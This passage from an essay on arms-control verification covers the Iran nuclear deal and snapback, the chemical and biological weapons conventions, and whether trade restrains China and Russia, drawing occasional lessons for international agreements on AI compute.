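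The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal that gave it the right to use snapback. Joe Biden's government later negotiated with Iran about returning to the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give, and the talks stalled in 2022.

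The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the 60% stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

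Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% would take little further work, roughly 60 separative work units per bomb, or about 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. In theory, 500 IR-1 centrifuges could complete this last step for one bomb in about seven weeks.

### Bombs and snapback

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a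 weapon, though in May one of them estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably under a week.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi, the agency's head, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart.

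By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback. They had offered to delay it if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Snapback worked as designed, since Russia and China opposed the sanctions but could not veto them. However, both called the outcome legally void and refused to apply the sanctions. The UN measures had never banned Iranian oil, most of which China was buying. Snapback could restore the legal duty to apply sanctions without being able to make a great power enforce them. When snapback came, Iran had already lost its enrichment plants and much of its trade, so the threat of more sanctions put limited pressure on it.

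Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. Two days after the second session, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that could have led to the enriched uranium being diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared it over on 8 July, according to a Persian version of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

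Fighting continued into November. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, cites an NBC report of almost daily Iranian attacks and of American strikes, most of which neither government had announced.

### What inspectors can reach now

Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which the bombing left undamaged. The agency does not know where the new plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it may be in a tunnel complex there, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance to the complex in early 2026.

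Dawn reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived. But the agency cannot confirm how much there is or where it is. It therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it to weapons, though this is not evidence that Iran has done so.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blames the US and Israeli attacks for the halt in inspections. He told the board that inspectors knew the fate of Iran's nuclear material to the last gram before the strikes, according to TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı*. That is close to true for the declared uranium, since inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, but not for the programme as a whole. The agency lost track of centrifuge production in February 2021, more than four years before the first strike, and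 Iran never answered its questions about the undeclared sites.

In November Iran told the IAEA that American threats of further attacks made normal inspections impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi has suggested returning to normal inspections gradually and revising the Cairo agreement to deal with the bombed sites.

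### What force achieved

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If so, the strikes removed more enrichment capacity than the deal had, and took less than two weeks.

But the deal had also reduced Iran's stock of enriched uranium and shown outsiders what remained. Before the strikes, inspectors at Natanz and Fordow would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had started enriching to 90%. Now a small hidden plant could be enough to reach that level, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many centrifuges the country has. Intelligence agencies may know more than the inspectors, but other governments cannot check their claims, and American claims about Iraq's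 weapons in 2003 were wrong.

Force also weakened the incentive to comply. A threat works only if the target expects to be safe once it complies. Both attacks came during negotiations, and the first came two days before another planned round of talks. Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of helping to bring about the bombing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state fears this when deciding whether to admit inspectors. Iran's concealment had weakened the other side's trust long before the attacks.

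Some proposals for AI agreements rely on similar threats of sabotage or attack. A strike could destroy a data centre, but copies of a trained model might survive elsewhere, as the uranium seems to have done.

### Why the deal failed

Supporters of the deal argue that it was working when the United States withdrew. The IAEA's reports support this claim, as does Iran's restraint for a year afterwards. Supporters also argue that sanctions led Iran to negotiate, which is only partly right, because an American concession mattered too. Iran had gone from fewer than 200 centrifuges to about 19,000 while foreign pressure was growing, and it agreed to limits only after the United States accepted that Iran could keep enriching uranium.

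Critics reply that the deal was temporary and left the programme intact. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them, and after ten years it could have built as many as 200 complete machines a year of each of two advanced types. Barack Obama said in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year breakout time could shrink almost to zero. The documents from Tehran gave further reason to think that Iran wanted to keep the option of a bomb. But leaving the deal made the danger arrive sooner. The limits on enrichment level and uranium stock would have lasted until January 2031, and Iran reached 60% enrichment almost ten years before that.

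A third explanation is that the United States, as the stronger party, could leave with little immediate harm to itself. Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete, while Trump could reverse the American side of the deal with a signature. Iran's main protection against a US withdrawal was its stored centrifuges, which critics saw as a flaw in the deal, but using them gave its opponents a reason to attack.

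This last explanation fits the order of events best, since Iran kept to the main limits until well after the United States left the deal. The critics' complaints help explain why leaving was so easy politically in the United States, where most of Congress had opposed the deal and the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. Senate approval might not have saved the deal, since the United States also left the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

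The United States and China are more evenly matched than the United States and Iran. If either left a compute cap, the other could resume its own training runs, whereas Iran could not respond in kind without risking attack. With the Iran deal in mind, Chinese negotiators might still refuse to dismantle data centres in return for a promise to lift chip controls, because a later US president could restore the controls in a day. Each side would be safer if it made only concessions that it could reverse as quickly as the other side could reverse its own.

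## Chemical and biological weapons, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Each bans a whole class of weapons, and nearly every country belongs to both, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance with the chemical treaty, but the biological treaty has no inspectors. Comparing the two might therefore show how much inspectors matter.

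| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 184 in 2022 | 193 |
| Permanent body | A support unit with four staff | The OPCW, with a budget of about $91 million a year |
| Declarations | Yearly reports that nobody checks | Mandatory, and inspectors check them |
| Inspections | None | Routine inspections, plus challenge inspections if a member asks |
| Complaints | Go to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | Go to a council of 41 members, where nobody has a veto |

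The chemical and biological weapons treaties both allow or ban a substance according to its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a factory may make chlorine to clean drinking water, but no one may produce either substance as a weapon. Inspectors can see the equipment but have to infer the owner's purpose.

### The Soviet biological programme

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became depositaries of the biological weapons treaty, which means they keep its official text and receive other countries' ratifications. Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, on advice that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because they did not expect cheating to bring much advantage.

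Soviet leaders saw more value in these weapons. Soon after signing the treaty, they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. At its peak, Biopreparat and the military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant anthrax. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year during wartime, according to its former director, Kanatjan Alibekov. He later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

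In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and asked for an explanation in March 1980. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and it was hard to disprove because the KGB had taken the hospital records. Soviet doctors repeated the explanation on a tour of the United States in 1988 and persuaded several American scientists.

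Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found it plausible, took a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed to interview victims' families and map where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

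Western governments learned about the wider programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States complained to Mikhail Gorbachev but kept the complaints private, partly to avoid weakening him at home. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw strong signs of weapons work, but their Soviet hosts denied it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it and that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Alibekov defected to the United States later that year.

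Russia agreed in September 1992 to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits ended within a few years. It never opened its military biological institutes. In recent years the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter that makes vaccine looks much like one that makes anthrax. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, other governments had good reason to demand an inspection, but they had no right to one under the treaty.

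### The protocol Washington rejected

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically feasible. Over the next two years VEREX assessed 21 measures, from satellite pictures and surveys of scientific journals to sampling, audits and permanent monitors at a site. It found that no measure would be enough alone but that some combinations could be useful. For example, inspectors can learn little about what a plant makes from a list of its fermenters, but they could compare the list with production records and with samples from the drains.

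Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations. Its supporters wanted governments considering cheating to be less sure they could hide it, though they did not expect inspectors to find every secret laboratory. By July 2001 the draft was 210 pages long, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. Pearson, Dando and Sims write in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states were willing to base an agreement on the chairman's text.

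On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that inspectors had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a guilty site. The United States also refused to keep negotiating, and *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called the two refusals a "double rejection".

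Mahley was arguing that inspections would reveal too little about cheats and too much about everyone else. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts no agreement in this situation. American drug companies also worried that inspections would expose their secrets, and they lobbied against intrusive visits. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when the original treaty was negotiated, disagreed with Mahley at a congressional hearing that month. Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), published with a summary of the hearing, records Leonard's view that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the United States safer.

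Six weeks later The New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. Pentagon contractors had also secretly assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do it. American officials said this was defensive work, which the treaty allows, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. The factory also supported part of Mahley's case, since it showed how easy it would be to hide one.

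The talks might have failed even without the American rejection. Several governments would not agree unless Western countries relaxed their export controls on biological equipment, and Western countries refused to relax them.

### Where the biological talks stand

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. That year Russia made the first formal complaint under the treaty to the Security Council, alleging that the United States was carrying out military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Whatever the complaint's merits, the United States, Britain, France and Russia could each have vetoed an investigation into their own conduct.

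In September 2025 Donald Trump surprised diplomats by promising to lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). The promise came after more than two decades of American opposition (The Trench, *A very thin gruel, indeed*, 2025). AI might help analysts search trade records and scientific papers for warning signs, but it could not show them what is inside a closed laboratory.

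The BWC Working Group is a long way from creating an inspectorate. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes to increase the support unit from four staff to seven and set up another group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

Even this modest package is in doubt, because every member must accept it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the August session, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding". CBW Events' earlier *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes a split between states that want all verification measures to be legally binding and states that would accept a mixture.

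By late August delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no state has to stand by the agreed paragraphs if the whole report fails, and the group has only one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

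### How the chemical treaty works

Countries that join the chemical treaty must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction and measured what went into the incinerators and neutralisation tanks. They also visit commercial plants, typically about 240 a year, to check that companies are not diverting dangerous chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are as weapons and how widely industry uses them.

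Chemical companies helped to design these rules and hosted trial inspections, whereas many drug companies resisted the biological protocol. The chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because its members may not trade chemicals on the first two lists with countries outside it and must get assurances about the final use before selling those countries anything on the third. American manufacturers estimated in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, according to AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023).

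The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons since 1997. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, each years behind the original schedule. The delays came mostly from cost, technical trouble and local opposition to incinerators, the kinds of problems that Chayes and Chayes thought explained most breaches. Other members responded with extensions and money. Germany contributed more than 350 million euros to destroying other countries' stocks, including Russia's, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

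### The inspection nobody requests

The chemical treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory where it suspects undeclared weapons. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop a request that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and must let it into the site within 108 hours of landing, though it may cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. This process is much faster than the one in Iran's nuclear deal, which allowed Iran to take 24 days.

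No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection, although AFP lists Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as members suspected in 2023 of having undeclared stocks, and the United States has publicly accused all four.

An inspection that finds nothing could help a state that is cheating. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that a rival is hiding nerve agent at a site, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it if it were there. They would then have a 40% chance of finding nerve agent and a 60% chance of finding nothing. If they found nothing, Washington should still think that the rival is probably cheating (0.4/0.6, or 67%), but the rival would present the result as proof of innocence. Washington might also have revealed how it learned about the site.

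The accused state could retaliate by demanding an inspection of an American laboratory. Congress prepared for this in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives no such right. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Other governments could cite these provisions to justify their own refusals.

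Fear of a challenge inspection may have kept some states honest, even though none has taken place. But the deterrent depends on the chance that another member would request one, and after almost 30 years without a request, a cheating state could reasonably think that chance was small. The first request would also look more hostile now than it would have in 1998, when members might still have made such inspections routine.

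### Syria

Syria had not joined the chemical weapons treaty when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. To avert them, Bashar al-Assad's government accepted a US-Russian plan, joined the treaty and gave up its declared arsenal, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them all out of the country by June 2014, during the civil war, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous at sea.

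Assad did not give up everything. According to AP (2026), his government declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100. Syrian forces were dropping chlorine from helicopters by April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left Syria. Syria did not have to declare its chlorine because countries everywhere use it to treat water.

OPCW investigators in Syria could at first establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the UN to name those responsible. The team blamed Assad's forces for several attacks, including the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and blamed the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the team's renewal later in 2017. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the agency name culprits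 itself.

The agency's new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Unusually, investigators of the 2017 attacks could compare impurities in the sarin with samples of the ingredients that Syria had surrendered in 2014. Inspecting the declared stock had not stopped the attacks, but it helped show who was responsible.

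In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to a member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty "largely symbolic". The United States had already imposed a heavier one by bombing a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, three chemical weapons sites in April 2018. Every attack the team has attributed to Assad's forces came before the 2018 strikes, though Washington alleged another in 2019. The strikes may have deterred further attacks, but Assad was also winning the war by then and had less need of chemical weapons.

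Inspectors gained full access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them visit suspected sites and interview witnesses, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found. In July its council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). Similarly, Muammar Gaddafi joined the treaty in 2004 but hid some of Libya's mustard gas shells, which the government that replaced him declared in 2011.

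Destroying Assad's remaining chemical weapons in Syria will take money that the OPCW does not have. The United States backs the plan to destroy them but is withholding money from the agency, which has to verify the destruction. By October, Washington had paid only 20% of its 17 million euro contribution for 2026, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The agency's head, Sabrina Dallafior, has ordered a pause in operational work from 1 December, which could include deployments to Syria.

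### Russia

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone smeared a nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family of poisons that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and that Russia had never declared. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack on the Skripals. In August 2020, another Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

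In both cases OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison but did not name a culprit. Russia denied involvement and accused Western governments of inventing the charges. Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection. One would have had little chance of success, because an assassin needs only a few grams of poison, which a laboratory could hide or destroy in minutes. In October 2021, 45 members used a milder procedure to ask Russia formally what had happened to Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

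The allegations from the war in Ukraine mostly concern weaker chemicals. The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The samples could identify the chemical but not who had used it. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* also mentions an OPCW report on a toxic substance from that front and says Ukraine now wants the agency to identify those responsible. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands have accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* gives a Ukrainian estimate of almost 3,000 soldiers affected by chemical attacks. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine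 of using them.

Other members have punished Russia by voting against it in elections to the OPCW's council. In 2023 it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed for re-election. It failed again in each of the next three years, and on 24 November 2026 it received only 46 votes, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that a military bloc now held more than a third of the seats, as TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) reports. The defeats have reduced Russia's influence and caused it some embarrassment, but Ukraine has continued to complain of chemical attacks.

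### Did inspectors make the difference?

On the face of it, the comparison strongly favours inspection. Members of the chemical treaty destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons under inspection. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its depositaries, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

But the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all chemical weapons, already wanted to get rid of most of them. Modern armies had masks and protective suits, the wind could blow gas back at the troops who released it, and both countries had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Old shells were also leaking. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, and in June 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production and cut their arsenals to 5,000 tonnes each. So the treaty was probably less deep, in Downs's sense,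 than it looks from the tonnage. Inspectors still made it easier for each country to finish destroying its weapons, because each could see that the other was doing the same.

Chemical arsenals are also easier to find than biological ones. An army needs many tonnes of nerve agent, along with factories, bunkers and shells, whereas a biological programme can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow more when needed. Even among chemical weapons, the treaty's agency has had less success with those that are harder to find. It verified the destruction of huge declared stocks, but with the same powers it missed some of Syria's hidden weapons and could not prevent poisonings with a few grams of Novichok.

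Determined inspectors can still uncover biological weapons. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and that it could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have given inspectors much weaker powers than they had in defeated Iraq.

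The importance of inspection can also be overstated. CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread the way many people had feared, and gives much of the credit to the treaty banning them, even though it has no inspectors. Most governments seem never to have wanted germ weapons and so had little temptation to cheat, but the treaty failed with the Soviet Union, which did want them.

The huge tonnage of weapons destroyed under the chemical treaty is a poor guide to what inspectors could achieve for AI. Governments were giving up weapons they no longer valued much, while the United States and China are both trying to build more capable models. The routine inspections of chemical plants are a closer parallel, since companies in rival countries let foreign inspectors into valuable businesses and still protect most of their secrets. But those companies can still sell nearly everything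 they make. A cap on compute would limit the product itself, so AI companies and their governments would have more reason to evade it.

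## Trade as a restraint on China and Russia

West Germany began buying Soviet gas in 1973, and the United States backed China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. In both cases, supporters hoped that trade would make a non-liberal state a more predictable partner. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* traces this idea to Montesquieu, who argued in 1748 that commerce softens people's manners, and to Immanuel Kant, who predicted in 1795 that a spirit of commerce incompatible with war would eventually take hold in every nation. China later repealed trade rules after losing cases at the WTO, but Russia invaded Ukraine and then cut off gas to most of its best customers.

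### How trade might restrain a state

Two states are interdependent if each would suffer real losses if trade between them stopped, which gives each a reason not to provoke the other. In the first section's example, with a large payoff from cheating (T = 9) and a discount factor of 0.8, an agreement needed a 75% yearly chance of detecting a violation to hold. If the injured state would also cut off trade worth 2 a year to the cheat, the cheat's yearly payoff after a collapse, P, would fall from 1 to −1, and the required chance of detection would halve to 37.5%.

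Exporters, ports, banks and other domestic groups that profit from trade can also press their government to avoid a quarrel. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, Russett, Oneal and Davis describe commerce as building cross-border ties that encourage accommodation.

Officials who meet for years in international bodies may also get used to consulting one another and start to care about their standing. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston looked for these effects among China's arms control diplomats. In *Social States* (2008) he argued that China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 partly because it did not want to be seen as the spoiler, even though the ban would hold back its small arsenal. But China has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States.

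The threat to stop trading is less reliable than it looks, because carrying it out also hurts the state that made it. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examined seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no lasting effect on their trade. *Come Sail Your Ships Around Me* (2026) found that trade recovered within months of a major wartime disruption to shipping because the industry adapted. A leader who expects trade to survive a war has less reason to avoid one.

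### What the statistics show

The best-known evidence that trade promotes peace comes from John Oneal and Bruce Russett. Using data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992, they estimated that pairs in which both states depended heavily on trade with each other were 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a militarised dispute in a given year. A militarised dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a war. Pairs that belonged to many of the same international organisations were 24% less likely to have one.

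Peace also encourages trade, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, therefore tested whether past trade helped to predict disputes after accounting for past disputes. The yearly chance of starting a fatal dispute was 0.86% for two neighbours that traded little and 0.58%, about a third lower, for similar neighbours that traded a lot. Greater democracy in the less democratic state reduced the chance by 86%, but that does not help governments dealing with China or Russia as they are.

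Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In data from 1870 to 1938, extensive interdependence made disputes more likely and had no effect on wars, though the sample contained only 14 wars. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, replied that trade still reduced conflict. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, showed that the choice of measure was enough to explain the disagreement. Oneal and Russett compared trade with a partner to the size of the economy, while Barbieri compared it to the country's total trade. The two measures are linked:

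trade with partner / GDP = (trade with partner / total trade) × (total trade / GDP)

A closed economy with a GDP of 1,000 might have total trade of 20, half of it with one neighbour. By Barbieri's measure it depends heavily on that neighbour (50%), but the trade is worth only 1% of its GDP. An open economy of the same size might trade 600, including 60 with the neighbour. The neighbour's share of its trade is only 10%, but a rupture would end trade worth 6% of its GDP. Barbieri's measure therefore tends to pick out closed economies, which get into more disputes. Trade as a share of GDP is the better measure for the argument about the cost of a rupture.

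The result is still uncertain. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* found that trade lost most of its statistical power once the analysis accounted for geography and for the links between disputes that involve the same states.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to if they traded a lot with others, since other partners can make up for the lost trade. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno 2017) combined the two effects by dividing a pair's trade with each other by their total trade. Pairs with a higher ratio were less likely to come into conflict, especially if they were near each other.

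The most convincing attempt to isolate the effect of trade is *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used the spread of air freight, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to them. According to CSIS, doubling trade between two countries cut their chance of military conflict by roughly 30%. If that chance started at 1% a year, the risk over 20 years would fall from about 18% to 13%.

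None of these studies measures whether states keep their treaties. A government could avoid fighting its trading partners and still cheat on agreements with them.

### When trade becomes a reason to fight

Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about today's trade than about the trade they expect. If a state depends on imports and expects its supplier to cut them off, it gains little from peace and may fight while it still can. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after the United States stopped selling it oil.

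Copeland studied 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991. He judged that economic interdependence mattered in 30 of them and that his theory fitted 26 of those. In Morelli and Sonno's summary, the liberal theory that trade restrains states fitted only about a tenth.

But Copeland chose periods that ended in a crisis or war, so his list would leave out cases where trade prevented a conflict. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham gives the example of Britain and the United States, which stayed at peace after a border crisis in Venezuela in 1895 and 1896 (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Oneal and Russett also tested the theory by comparing pairs of states whose trade was equally high but had recently been rising, steady or falling. Pairs with falling trade were very slightly less likely to have a fatal dispute (0.55%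 a year, against 0.58% for steady trade), the reverse of what Copeland would expect. That test is not decisive either, because trade can hold steady or rise until the day an embargo begins.

Copeland's theory suggests that threatening to cut off a rival's trade can backfire. City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy* quotes a later version of the theory, in which states take a harder line when they believe trade restrictions will lead to economic and then military decline.

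Other scholars are more concerned with what states do to each other through trade than with whether they fight. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks for money, data and goods grow around a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can use it against others. The government can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Liberals, by contrast, tended to assume that interdependence makes both sides vulnerable.

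SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, is one such hub. After 2001 it gave the United States data on suspected terrorists' transfers, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for. A government also needs suitable laws. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from the internet.

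A state that controls a chokepoint in trade can hurt the other side with little harm to itself. That state may then behave worse, while the dependent state looks for other suppliers. Farrell argues in *The Weaponized World Economy* that since 2025 the United States has faced the kind of pressure it used to apply, for example when it and China restricted each other's supplies of chips and rare earths.

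### What China promised in 2001

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001 after 15 years of negotiations. It agreed to lower its tariffs, open industries such as banking and insurance to foreign companies, and publish its trade rules. It also accepted some obligations that most members did not have, including a ban on export taxes on all but 84 listed products. In return, Chinese exporters gained more secure access to foreign markets, and the US Congress stopped voting every year on whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods.

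China's government says it then reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and rules and 190,000 local ones. Premier Zhu Rongji used the commitments to push through changes that state companies and local officials had resisted. So some powerful people in Beijing had domestic reasons to want China to comply, whatever other countries did.

A WTO complaint starts with talks between the two governments. If they don't settle within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three experts. Until 2019 the losing side could appeal the panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so no country could veto a ruling against itself, whereas Russia can veto resolutions against it in the UN Security Council. The loser then normally had up to 15 months to change its rules.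 If it did not, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, for example with extra tariffs on the loser's goods.

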